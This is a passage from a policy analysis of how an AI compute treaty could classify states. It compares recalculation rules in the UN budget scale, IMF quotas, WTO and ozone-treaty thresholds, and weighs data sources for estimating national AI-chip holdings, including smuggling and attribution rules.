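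BIS may have gone further than the law allows. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. BIS also said the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

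### How long the lists lasted

| Classification | Dates | Duration | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE needs chip licences as a D:4 country | October 2023 to 10 July 2026 | About two years and nine months | BIS, by a new rule |
| Three tiers of the Diffusion rule | Effective 13 January 2025; abandoned 13 May 2025; rescinded 19 November 2026 | Four months as policy, 22 months on paper | BIS, by a new rule; it would review the caps with three other departments |
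| UAE in A:5 | From 10 July 2026 | No end date | BIS, by a new rule |
| G42 and Core42 approved | 10 July 2026 to 6 April 2027 | 270 days | BIS, by notice |
| Licences for five more countries | From 19 November 2026 | No end date | BIS, by a new rule; the Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser |

American law lets BIS make such changes quickly because it exempts many export rules from the usual requirements for advance notice, public comment and a delay before taking effect. BIS invited comments on the November rule, but *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the deadline as 19 January 2027, two months after the licences became compulsory. By contrast, adding Cyprus to Annex I took at least nineteen months.

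A single government that controls a list can therefore change it quickly in response to events. But these quick changes did not make the lists a better record of who had compute. BIS made them because a new president rejected his predecessor's policy, because the UAE was a useful military partner, and because chips were reaching China. BIS could have responded just as quickly to new compute figures, but none of the three changes was based on such figures. Frequent changes also make planning harder. BIS had presented the Diffusion rule's caps as a three-year roadmap to help with planning, but dropped them after four months.

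A treaty could not simply copy this procedure. BIS controls exports of chips that other countries want, so it can change their status without their consent and offer a better one in return for investments or stricter export controls. A treaty that gave heavier duties to large holders of compute would need those states to accept inspectors and pay for them, and a state that disliked its new tier could refuse to ratify the change or leave the treaty. The parties could speed up reclassification by letting a treaty body change members' tiers without their approval. The climate convention did not allow that, even in its scheduled review of Annex I.

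## How existing treaties recalculate shares and thresholds

China's share of the United Nations' regular budget rose from 12% in 2019 to 20% in 2025. Its quota at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which determines what it pays in and most of its votes, has stayed at about 6.4% since 2016. Both organisations have a formula that relies heavily on national income, and their staff regularly update the figures. They differ in what has to happen before a new figure changes a country's obligations. In some trade and ozone treaties, a state's treatment changes once it passes a threshold.

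### The parts of a recalculated duty

A recalculated duty has eight parts. The UN scale of assessments, which divides the regular budget among member states, shows most of them. Its current settings come from the UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) and the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024).

| Part | What it settles | UN scale for 2025 to 2027 |
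|---|---|---|
| Measure | What counts | Gross national income, less an allowance for foreign debt |
| Data source | Who supplies the figures and fills gaps | Government questionnaires; UN statisticians estimate what is missing |
| Averaging window | How many past years count | Three years (2020–2022) and six years (2017–2022), with the two results averaged |
| Interval | How often the duty changes | Every three years |
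| Threshold | Where a state's treatment changes | World average income per person: $11,897 over three years, $11,473 over six |
| Entry and exit rule | How a state crosses the threshold | No waiting period; a crossing in either direction counts at the next reset |
| Caps and floors | The limits on any state's duty | At most 22%, or 0.01% for a least developed country; at least 0.001% |
| Certification | Who makes the result binding | An expert committee calculates it and the General Assembly adopts it |

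For a duty divided in proportion to a measure, let mᵢ be state i's measure, averaged over the window, and let B be the total cost. With n states, the share and the duty of state i are:

sᵢ = mᵢ ÷ (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

Dᵢ = sᵢ × B

A ceiling on the largest state's share shifts part of that state's cost to the other states. If its share would be s and the ceiling is c, the largest state pays c × B. Every other state pays (1 − c) ÷ (1 − s) times what it would have paid without the ceiling, unless it has a limit of its own.

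State i enters a tier when its share sᵢ ≥ T in each of the last p years, and leaves when sᵢ < U in each of the last q years. If U is lower than T, or if p and q are greater than one, a state near the threshold will not switch tiers with every small change. T and U can also be absolute amounts or amounts per person. The years can be fixed in advance, as in CORSIA, the international scheme for offsetting airlines' emissions, which exempts some states based on their share of air traffic in 2018.

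The length of the averaging window can greatly affect a state's share. In the earlier example of three states, suppose that C goes from 80,000 to 800,000 H100-equivalents in a single year while A stays at 800,000 and B at 120,000. C now has 46.5% of the world's compute. Its three-year average is 320,000, or 25.8% of the total, and its six-year average is 200,000, or 17.9%. The UN's method takes the midpoint of these two shares, so C would pay 21.8% of the costs, less than half its current share of compute. Even with annual recalculation and no delay in the data, C's share of the costs would take six years to match its share of compute.

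### From national income to a UN bill

The Committee on Contributions, a group of 18 experts, prepares the UN scale in these steps:

1. It averages each state's income over the window, in US dollars. It normally uses market exchange rates, but replaced them for Iran, Lebanon and Venezuela because they distorted those countries' incomes.
2. It deducts 12.5% of the foreign debt of poorer borrowing countries for each year, as if they were repaying it over eight years.
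3. It gives relief to every state whose income per person is below the world average. The state's share falls by 80% of the percentage gap. If the average were $5,000 and a state had $1,000, the gap would be 80% and the reduction 64%.
4. It adds the cost of this relief to the shares of states above the average, except the United States.
5. It applies the floor, the cap for least developed countries and the 22% ceiling.
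6. It does all this for both windows and averages the two results.

The adjustments have large effects:

| State | Share of world income | UN rate, 2025 to 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.976% | 22.000% |
| China | 18.448% | 20.004% |
| Japan | 5.500% | 6.930% |
| India | 3.153% | 1.106% |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.967% | 1.217% |
| Bangladesh | 0.460% | 0.010% |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.456% | 0.574% |

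Bangladesh and the United Arab Emirates have almost the same total income, but the Emirates pay 57 times as much. Most of that gap comes from the cap for least developed countries. Without it, Bangladesh's rate would be about 0.17%. A compute treaty could include similar relief for poor states, but drafters would have to decide whether it should reduce only a state's payments or its inspections as well.

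In 1995 a UN working group agreed that national income was in theory a worse measure of a state's ability to pay than gross national disposable income, which also counts money such as remittances from workers abroad. The UN still uses national income because too few states report the alternative. By June 2024 only 65 states, which together paid 39% of the budget, had supplied their disposable income figures for 2022.

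Territorial disputes can arise even over income and population figures. In 2024 one Committee member wanted to move the data for Mayotte from France to the Comoros, include northern Cyprus in the data for Cyprus, and remove the Golan Heights from Israel's figures. He also wanted the Committee to use Russia's recent census, which another member opposed because it counted Crimea's population. The other members rejected his proposal, and the Committee could not hold a vote because too few members were present. A compute treaty would face similar disputes over data centres in contested territory, and a separate problem with data centres whose owners are abroad.

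### China's rise and the American ceiling

China's rate was 12.005% for 2019 to 2021, a figure also used in a peacekeeping assessment by the United Nations (2019). It rose to 15.254% for the next three years and to 20.004% for 2025 to 2027. The UN billed its members about $3.15 billion for its 2024 regular budget, and at that level the latest rise adds about $150 million a year to China's bill.

Economic growth explains only part of this. Between the two latest scales, China's share of world income in the underlying data grew by 10.6%, but its rate grew by 31.1%. China's income per person had passed the world average in the three-year window, so in that half of the calculation it stopped receiving relief and began paying for other states' relief. Russia's income per person also passed the average, and its rate rose by 12.2% even though its share of world income fell slightly.

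The jump at the threshold comes from the way the UN pays for the relief. A state that crosses the threshold loses any relief it had and takes on a surcharge of 13.6%. Before 1979 all states shared the cost, so crossing was less abrupt. But the threshold was then a fixed dollar amount, and some states just below it could end up paying more than they received. The Assembly changed the rule to protect them, which made the jump larger. From 1986 it also limited how much any state's rate could change from one scale to the next. Those limits also caused distortions, and the Assembly had phased them out by the 2001 scale.

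A drafter can avoid most of the jump by reducing relief gradually to zero and spreading its cost over all the states. The jump is harder to avoid in a treaty with tiers, because a state is either subject to inspections or not. The UN's experience suggests that, where possible, states' payments should be proportional rather than depend on their tier.

The United States pays less than its share of income because of the ceiling, which the Assembly lowered from 25% to 22% in 2001. Without a ceiling, the American rate would have been 25.283%. Other states pay the remaining 3.283 percentage points, which would have been about $103 million of the 2024 bill. Their extra share changes as the American economy grows or shrinks relative to the rest of the world. It was 8.467 points in the 2007 to 2009 scale and only 0.762 points in the 2016 to 2018 scale.

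The ceiling limits the UN's dependence on one payer, but a state at the ceiling pays the same rate even if its share of world income grows. If the US share rose to 30%, the US rate would still be 22%. Under a similar ceiling in a compute treaty, the largest holder's payments would stop tracking its compute, possibly from the first day. Drafters could accept such a ceiling for the budget, but not for reporting or inspection.

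The UN also divides its members into tiers for peacekeeping costs. The five permanent members of the Security Council, in level A, pay more than their regular rate, while least developed countries, in level J, receive a 90% discount. United Nations documents show that the Assembly revised the levels when it adopted the 2019 scale and that they were updated again for 2025 to 2027, although the Assembly names the members of level C in a resolution. China's place in level A does not depend on its income, but its surcharge is calculated from its regular rate. According to the United Nations (2026), China's regular rate of 20.004% rises to 23.766% for peacekeeping.

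### Why the UN does not recalculate every year

The Committee first considered automatic annual recalculation in 1997. This approach would keep the method fixed for three years but replace the oldest year of data with a new one each year. Supporters say it would reflect wars, disasters and pandemics sooner and spread large increases over several years. Opponents say that governments would find their bills harder to predict, that the Assembly would have to approve a scale every year, and that peacekeeping bills would go out in smaller instalments, which would disrupt cash flow.

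The Committee accepts that annual recalculation is technically feasible. But under the Assembly's rules, a scale should last at least three years unless it is clear that states' relative ability to pay has changed substantially. In June 2025, according to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions*, members again decided only to study the question further. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2025) already includes an updated scale as an annex, but states continue to pay at the rates adopted in 2024.

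The current UN scale uses no income figures later than 2022, but it will apply until December 2027. The UN can tolerate this delay because shares of world income usually move by only a few per cent over three years. Shares of compute can change much faster, because chips can be moved between countries.

### A new rate does not guarantee payment

The General Assembly has the final say on the scale, but in December 2024 it adopted the Committee's figures, raising China's rate by almost a third. No state had a veto, and the resolution passed by 157 votes to 5 with 2 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly. The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2018) had passed without a vote.

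Other organisations adopt rates based on the UN scale, so resetting it also changes what states owe to them. Health Policy Watch's *China's 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* reports that China was one of two states at a World Health Organization (WHO) board meeting to oppose a 20% increase in members' dues for 2026. China cited the weak world economy, but its WHO rate was also rising from 15% to 20%, so it would bear more of any increase. A state whose compute share rose quickly might accept its new percentage and then oppose a larger budget for inspectors.

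The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) charges the United States 22% of its regular programme contributions and China 20.006%. FAO's *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026) shows that on 31 May 2026 the United States owed $156 million and €102 million, more than half of it for 2025 and earlier. China had not yet paid its 2026 dues but had no older debts, and Japan had paid all it owed.

A formula can calculate a state's share correctly without ensuring that the state pays it. The UN has been short of money since at least 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* reports that the Secretary-General attributed the shortages to late and missing payments, particularly by the United States. In June 2026 the General Assembly changed its financial rules to ease the shortages temporarily. A state can lose its vote in the Assembly if its arrears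 reach the amount it owed for the previous two years, so a large contributor has room to delay payment.

### Trade rules that depend on a share of the market

The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) subsidies agreement, in force since 1995, bans export subsidies but makes exceptions for developing countries. Under Article 27.6, a developing country becomes "export competitive" in a product, and loses its exception for it, once its exports reach 3.25% of world trade in that product for two consecutive calendar years. It must then phase out its export subsidies for the product over two years, or over eight if it is one of the poorer countries covered by Annex VII.

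The agreement sets no interval for checking these shares. The threshold has no effect unless a country reports that it has reached it or a WTO member asks the Secretariat to calculate the share. The two-year rule covers how a country loses its exemption, but the article does not specify whether the country regains it if its exports later fall.

In 2010 the United States asked for a calculation of India's share of the textile and clothing trade, and the result put India above the threshold. Governments still disagreed about what the result required. The agreement defines a product as a "section heading" of the international customs classification, which could mean a whole section, such as all textiles, or a much narrower heading within it. Under the broad reading, a country that dominates trade in one kind of shirt might stay below the threshold, while the narrow reading could put it above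 the threshold for shirts but not for cloth. A state's compute share would also depend on how the treaty defines the product, since the state might have a large share of training chips and a small share of all AI chips.

India eventually lost its exemption under a different test. Annex VII names countries that may keep export subsidies until their income per person reaches $1,000. In 2001 trade ministers clarified that income must stay at that level for three consecutive years, measured in constant 1990 dollars. They also clarified that a country regains the exemption if its income falls back below $1,000. The WTO Secretariat updates the income figures every year, and the 2017 update showed that India had been above the threshold from 2013 to 2015.

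The United States brought a case against India in 2018, and a WTO panel ruled the following year that the exemption had ended. India appealed in November 2019, shortly before the WTO's Appellate Body lost the members it needed to hear cases. The ruling therefore never became binding, and the two governments dropped the dispute in 2023 as part of a wider settlement. India had meanwhile replaced its main export incentive scheme with one that it described as compatible with WTO rules, so the ruling probably had some effect. The annual calculation had shown that India's status had changed, but the WTO could not enforce the result.

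The WTO's Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, in force since September 2025, also has a share-based threshold, but its effect is minor. Developing countries that catch no more than 0.8% of the world's marine fish can report certain additional information every four years instead of every two. The WTO Secretariat takes the shares from the latest published FAO data. The world catch is roughly 80 million tonnes a year, so the threshold is about 640,000 tonnes.

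A separate draft on subsidies that contribute to overfishing would give the same percentage much more weight, exempting developing countries below 0.8% from the main ban. A country would lose the exemption only after exceeding 0.8% for three consecutive years, and would regain it after three consecutive years below. These rules for losing and regaining the exemption are unusually complete, but trade ministers failed to adopt the draft in Abu Dhabi in early 2024, so no state has yet gained or lost an exemption under it.

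For compute, a three-year wait would protect a state from heavy duties caused by one unusual year. It would also mean that a state quickly building data centres had lighter oversight for three years, plus the time the data took to arrive.

### The ozone treaty's limit per person

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Article 5 let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kg per person a year of the main controlled chemicals. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, weighted by the damage each chemical does to the ozone layer. A country could qualify when it joined or later, until 1 January 1999.

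The limit applied only to states that the parties recognised as developing countries. The protocol did not define the term, so the parties agreed on a list in 1989. They added Turkey at its request in 1991, long before the parties to the climate convention settled Turkey's status under that treaty. Each country reported its consumption, the secretariat calculated the figure per person, and the Meeting of the Parties dealt with disputed cases.

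Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates changed status under this rule, as did Singapore. The two Gulf states began outside Article 5 because of their high consumption, and they contributed to the Multilateral Fund, which pays for developing countries' cuts. The parties reviewed the status of such countries in Decision V/4 of 1993 and Decision VI/5 of 1994, and both Gulf states came to operate under Article 5. The Emirates had about two million people in the early 1990s, so it could qualify by using less than roughly 600 tonnes a year.

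The test moved these states from stricter duties to lighter ones, even though all three were rich. It measured use of a few chemicals, which is a poor guide to whether a government can afford to replace them. It also gave countries near the line a reason to cut their use early, which was good for the ozone layer. A similar per-person limit for compute would be misleading for small states. The United Arab Emirates could be far above a limit that India would never reach, even if India had more chips in total. The danger from a training run does not depend on the size of the local population.

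After 1998 the classification became almost a fixed list. By 2010 developing countries had to stop using most of the chemicals in the original test, so a limit of 0.3 kg could no longer distinguish between those countries. Later departures from Article 5 were voluntary, with Slovenia, Malta, Cyprus and Romania asking to leave between 2000 and 2007 as they joined or prepared to join the European Union. Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are still under Article 5.

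When the parties extended the protocol to another family of chemicals in 2016, under the Kigali Amendment, they returned to a list instead of reviving the test. They divided the Article 5 countries into two groups and named the ten that would start their cuts later: India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the six Arab Gulf monarchies. The test's threshold was tied to one generation of technology and had expired with it. Parties to a treaty that counts H100-equivalents would have to revise the unit as chips change, or the treaty's threshold could become just as irrelevant.

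### IMF quotas

The IMF has the most elaborate formula of these organisations. In the version adopted in 2008, a member's calculated quota share is:

(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

Each variable is the member's share of the world total, and the IMF rescales the results to add up to 100%. GDP is a three-year average weighted 60% to market exchange rates and 40% to local purchasing power. Openness measures a country's payments to and receipts from abroad over five years. Variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate. The exponent slightly favours small members. Before rescaling, it raises a share of 0.1% by about 41% and a share of 20% by about 8%.

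IMF staff update these calculations regularly, and in recent updates China's calculated share has been roughly twice its actual quota share of 6.4%. The calculations are not binding. Any change in quotas needs approval from the Board of Governors with 85% of the total votes, and the consent of each member whose quota would change. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, so it can block any change by itself.

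Realignment can be slow. In the last one, governors agreed in 2010 to increase China's quota share from 4.0% to 6.4%, along with other changes, but the new quotas did not take effect until January 2016, after the US Congress had approved them.

The IMF quota review that ended in December 2023 changed no member's share. Governors approved a 50% increase in every member's quota and asked the Executive Board to develop approaches to realigning shares by June 2025. That date passed without any new shares. Even the equal increase was slow, because members holding 85% of quotas had to consent for it to take effect. Too few had consented by the first deadline, in November 2024, and the IMF extended it more than once. The IMF must review quotas at least every five years, so the next review is due by December 2028, but it can end without changing them.

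### Why some formulas moved duties

The main difference between the UN and the IMF is what happens if members disagree. The UN scale ends in 2027, and without a new one the UN could not bill its members for 2028. The Assembly therefore has to adopt a new scale, and the easiest choice is to apply new data to the old method, which it has used for nine scales in a row. Budget decisions need a two-thirds majority, so a state facing a large increase cannot stop it alone. At the IMF, the old quotas continue until members replace them, so a government that would lose from a realignment can wait.

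A higher UN rate costs a state money and brings no extra votes, so most states are happy for their share to fall. A higher IMF quota, by contrast, brings votes and access to larger loans, so states whose economies have shrunk relative to others have a reason to defend their old shares. An AI treaty could use compute to divide its costs without using it to distribute votes. If it did both, recalculating shares would probably become as hard as it is at the IMF, especially with American and Chinese vetoes.

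Averaging windows and caps reduced the changes at the UN but did not stop them. The WTO and Montreal Protocol tests had problems that better statistics would not have fixed. The WTO's export-share test had a clear threshold and a two-year rule, but it depended on someone asking for a calculation. The Montreal Protocol's test reclassified states only while its measure was still relevant and its entry period was open.

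The UN scale is still weak evidence that states would accept inspections by formula. Members' bills for the regular budget totaled only about $3.15 billion in 2024, yet the largest contributor pays late. India's export subsidies are a closer comparison, because a calculated figure required an unwilling government to change its policies. The resulting five-year dispute ended in a settlement rather than a binding ruling.

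## What data an annual compute share would need

The UN calculates its members' dues from national income, which governments already measure. Few governments, if any, publish a count of the AI chips in their territory. An agency calculating compute shares every year would therefore start with figures that companies, customs offices and researchers compile for other reasons. China's calculated share could range from about 5% to 18%, depending on which of these figures the agency used.

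| Data | Starting point | Result | Delay in recent releases | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Company revenue and prices | A world total | Two to three months | No countries |
| Chip owners | Sales, plus reports of large purchases | Totals for the largest companies | About three months | Smaller owners |
| Customs records | Imports, exports and local production | Totals by country | Four months to more than two years | Smuggling, and product codes that mix AI chips with others |
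| Site databases | Satellite images and announcements | Individual data centres | Varies by site; seven months in one case | Small and secret sites |
| Declared inventories | Operators' reports | Chips at each site | Set by the treaty | Whatever operators leave out |

### Counting chips as companies sell them

Epoch AI maintains the most complete public count of AI chips sold. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains that the method differs by company. Nvidia and AMD publish revenue but rarely the number of chips, so the researchers divide the revenue among chip models, then divide each model's share by its estimated price. Google buys its chips through Broadcom, so they start from Broadcom's revenue. For Amazon, they start from two campuses with about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, assume these are about half of the total, and estimate 2 to 3 million. They can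 check their largest number, the one for Nvidia, because the company has disclosed that it shipped four million Hopper and three million Blackwell chips up to October 2025, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes.

The Huawei figures are weaker because they combine other analysts' estimates. For 2025, Epoch estimates about 800,000 Huawei Ascend chips, equivalent to 450,000 to 620,000 H100s. The US Commerce Department estimated only 200,000 chips. Even if all of those were the faster of Huawei's two main models, they would be equivalent to about 160,000 H100s, far below Epoch's range. The department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. But if its figure is right for all Ascend chips, Epoch's error range is much too narrow.

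Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's compute, summed across all companies, at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates that figure to 8 January 2026. By April, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, implied a total of about 22 million at the end of 2025, since it equated 660,000 H100-equivalents with roughly 3% of the world's stock. Newer data probably explain part of the difference, since the Nvidia figures available in January stopped in October.

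An agency that divided a state's newest count by an older world total would overstate that state's share. Epoch's April figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production. That is 5.5% of the newer world total of 22 million, but 8% of the older total of 15 million.

Sales data also overstate how many chips are in use. A chip that Nvidia has sold may sit unused for months until a building and a power supply are ready, and a running total of sales can include old chips that have failed or that their owners have scrapped.

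### From a world total to countries

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) assigns the chips to companies. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. All five are American, so the United States would have at least 71% if a treaty counted chips by the owner's nationality. The data are much less informative about other states, most of whose chips are in the remaining 29%. Epoch AI groups many of the owners of those chips as "Other" and, according to its methodology, has no comprehensive breakdown of them. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the estimates rely heavily on the public part of analysts' research.

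Customs records come closer to what a treaty would need. In October 2026 Epoch AI launched an explorer that combines them with estimates of domestic production. According to Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, uses the explorer to report that the United States received 60% to 63% of new compute in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. An agency would therefore calculate a higher American share from the latest deliveries than from all deliveries since 2022.

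The basic calculation adds a country's AI chip imports to its own production and subtracts its exports. It works only if customs officers can recognise AI chips. World Trade Atlas warns that the product codes behind its trade figures also cover ordinary processors and computers, so they cannot isolate AI accelerators. Under those codes, a country that assembled laptops could look like a major holder of AI compute. Standardised trade data can also arrive too late for an annual calculation. OEC BotMarket's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, published in March 2026, had no figures later than 2023.

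Two countries can also record the same trade differently. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch considers the pattern consistent with smuggling. In an American criminal case over servers made by Supermicro, chips worth $2.5 billion came to about 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.8% of the world total. Whether an agency counted those chips in Malaysia or China would depend on which country's records it used. The choice would change China's share only slightly, but the chips could be most of Malaysia's share.

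Export licences are a poorer guide, because an approved chip may never arrive. The United States approved nearly 900,000 AI chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*. If they were all Nvidia H200s, which are about as fast as H100s, and all arrived, they would increase China's 1.2 million H100-equivalents by three-quarters. But governments can change policy between approval and delivery. In July 2025 the United States lifted its ban on a weaker chip, the H20, and China then restricted imports of it.

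### How a ranking gave the Emirates more compute than the world had

Site databases list individual data centres and clusters, which are groups of chips that work together. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues published a large dataset of AI supercomputers in 2025 and estimated that it covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total performance. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, an unofficial tally of Epoch's cluster data, lists 786 clusters, of which only 482 have a confirmed location and speed. Based on those 482, the United States has 77.6% of the world's computing speed and China has 10.8%. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch's data as lower bounds because China discloses so little.

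Such a database can also overstate a country's compute. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranked the United Arab Emirates second to the United States, with 23.1 million H100-equivalents. That was about one and a half times the world total that Epoch reported in January 2026.

The ranking's compute total for the Emirates is inconsistent with its other figures for the country. It listed about 188,000 chips, so each would have had to be as fast as 123 H100s to reach that total. In Epoch's smuggling figures, an Nvidia B200, one of the fastest chips then on sale, counts as about 2.5 H100s. Even if all 188,000 chips had been B200s, the total would have been about 470,000 H100-equivalents. The ranking also listed 6,400 megawatts of power for the Emirates, or 277 watts per H100-equivalent, while Epoch's world figures for January imply about 670 watts.

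Planned data centres probably explain most of the error. The Federal Reserve reports that Epoch's cluster data include sites planned up to 2030 and some with no date. The Emirates had announced a five-gigawatt campus, which appears in Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* and could account for most of the 6,400 megawatts. Developers often announce a site's power supply long before its number of chips. A researcher can then estimate the site's future compute from its power, but has no chip count to enter beside the estimate.

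Other countries' figures fit this explanation. Mr Branding's *United States Anchors the Field* (2025), which reproduces the table on a blog, shows 133 H100-equivalents per chip for Saudi Arabia and 250 for South Korea, but a plausible 2.5 for France and 0.6 for China. The ranking also appears to use Epoch's data. Voronoi, which names Epoch as its source, gives the top ten countries a total of 79 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting the blog table's total of about 40 million for the nine countries below the United States leaves about 39 million for the United States, which is consistent with TRG's account of the US lead.

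The ranking would have misled a treaty body because it gave the Emirates 58 times as much compute as China, whose 230 listed clusters came to only 400,000 H100-equivalents. An agency would have to exclude chips that were not yet installed, which can far outnumber those in operation. For systems built around Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell chips, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted 100,128 chips in operation, 308,640 that companies were installing and 1.66 million that they had only announced.

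### One data centre, three possible answers

Even with a perfect count of chips, the parties would have to agree which state each one belongs to. They could choose among three attribution rules:

- **Location:** a chip counts towards the state where it is installed.
- **Owner:** a chip counts towards the state where the company that owns it has its headquarters.
- **User:** a chip counts towards the state where the company that uses it has its headquarters.

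Suppose a data centre in Malaysia has 100,000 H100-equivalents, all owned by an American company that rents 60,000 to a Chinese AI developer and 40,000 to Malaysian banks. Suppose also that the world total is 20 million, and that Malaysia has another 120,000 that count towards its share under any rule.

| Rule | Where the data centre counts | Malaysia's total | Malaysia's share |
|---|---|---|---|
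| Location | Malaysia: 100,000 | 220,000 | 1.1% |
| Owner | United States: 100,000 | 120,000 | 0.6% |
| User | China: 60,000; Malaysia: 40,000 | 160,000 | 0.8% |

If heavier duties began at a 1% share of compute, Malaysia would have them only if compute were counted by location. The choice of counting rule would also determine whether Stargate UAE counts as Emirati or American compute.

The example is close to reality. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their users, so its government could not easily check this estimate. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that rented foreign compute could make up a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026 and a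 third a year later, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. China's compute would then be a third larger under the user rule than under the location rule in 2026, and 50% larger in 2027.

The user rule needs the most data, but the least is available for it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* covers five developers, all American. The rule also needs a definition of a user. The American licensing rule of November 2026 traces a customer to the headquarters of its ultimate parent company, as the National Law Review explains, and includes customers who get access through an intermediary. But if a Chinese developer used rented chips to run a chatbot for people in Brazil, a treaty could reasonably count either the developer or those people as the users.

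Location is the most practical basis for inspections, because the host state controls access to the building and inspectors can count the chips inside. Counting by owner could suit budget contributions, since it would charge the state whose companies profit from the chips. Parties could use different rules for different duties, but they would all have to use the same rule for each duty. If Malaysia counted the data centre by location and the United States counted it by owner, it would be counted twice and the world's shares would add up to more than 100%.

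### Estimating smuggled chips

Smuggling makes it hard to establish where chips are, and the best estimates of its scale are very wide. *Diversion and resale* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally up to the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Epoch's researchers combined two estimates to get this range.

They first added up the chips in court cases and press reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. They assumed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the smuggling, though possibly as little as 10% or as much as 80%. They based this assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Their estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

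The other estimate was based on the black market inside China. The researchers multiplied the likely number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (about 200 to 12,000). They made similar calculations for 2025 and added an allowance for chips that bypassed dealers. This gave 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Averaging the two estimates produced a range with a smaller ratio of top to bottom than either had alone. This range may be too narrow, because both estimates draw on several of the same cases and press investigations. Two earlier studies are compatible with Epoch's range. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents up to the end of 2025. But ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch borrowed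 part of its model, so the three are not independent.

### How the unit changes China's share

These are some of the answers an agency could get for China. The percentages for smuggled and rented chips are shares of 22 million H100-equivalents.

| Basis of the count | China's share |
|---|---|
| H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production, end of 2025 | 5.5% |
| The same, plus the low, median or high estimate of smuggling | 6.8%, 8.5% or 12.7% |
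| Customs records and domestic production, 2022 to June 2026 | Just under 10% |
| Number of chips over the same period | 18% |
| Power in gigawatts, from Epoch's data on owners | About 11% |
| ChinaTalk's total, including compute rented abroad | About 13% |

China's share of compute is 5.5% when measured in H100-equivalents and 11% when measured in gigawatts, because Chinese companies have many less efficient chips that use more electricity for the same amount of work. Power is easier to verify than chips because utilities already meter it, but a treaty that measured power would overstate China's share of computing capacity. Counting chips would also overstate it, because the average Chinese chip is only a little over half as fast as the world average.

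Epoch calculates H100-equivalents from a chip's peak speed on 8-bit operations, whereas the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty uses 16-bit operations. Neither measure accounts for memory or the connections between chips, which matter greatly for inference (running a finished model). Epoch has therefore created an index of how many requests a chip can handle at once when a model works as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps. On this index, world capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

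According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian-language report on the index, one GB300, a newer Nvidia chip, has eight times the inference capacity of an H200. Suppose that one state has 100,000 GB300s and another has 250,000 H200s. If a GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents and an H200 as one, the two states have equal shares of compute. On the inference index, the first has 76% of their combined capacity and the second has 24%. The index still needs more testing, since a GB300 reached only about half of its predicted capacity when Epoch ran the Kimi K3 model on it. For a treaty mainly about training, peak speed is probably the better measure, because the draft training limits are also set in operations.

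An agency could also try to infer a country's chips from the work they do. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* did this by estimating the workloads of Chinese AI services. It reached almost the same number as a companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which added up legal, smuggled, domestic and rented chips and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

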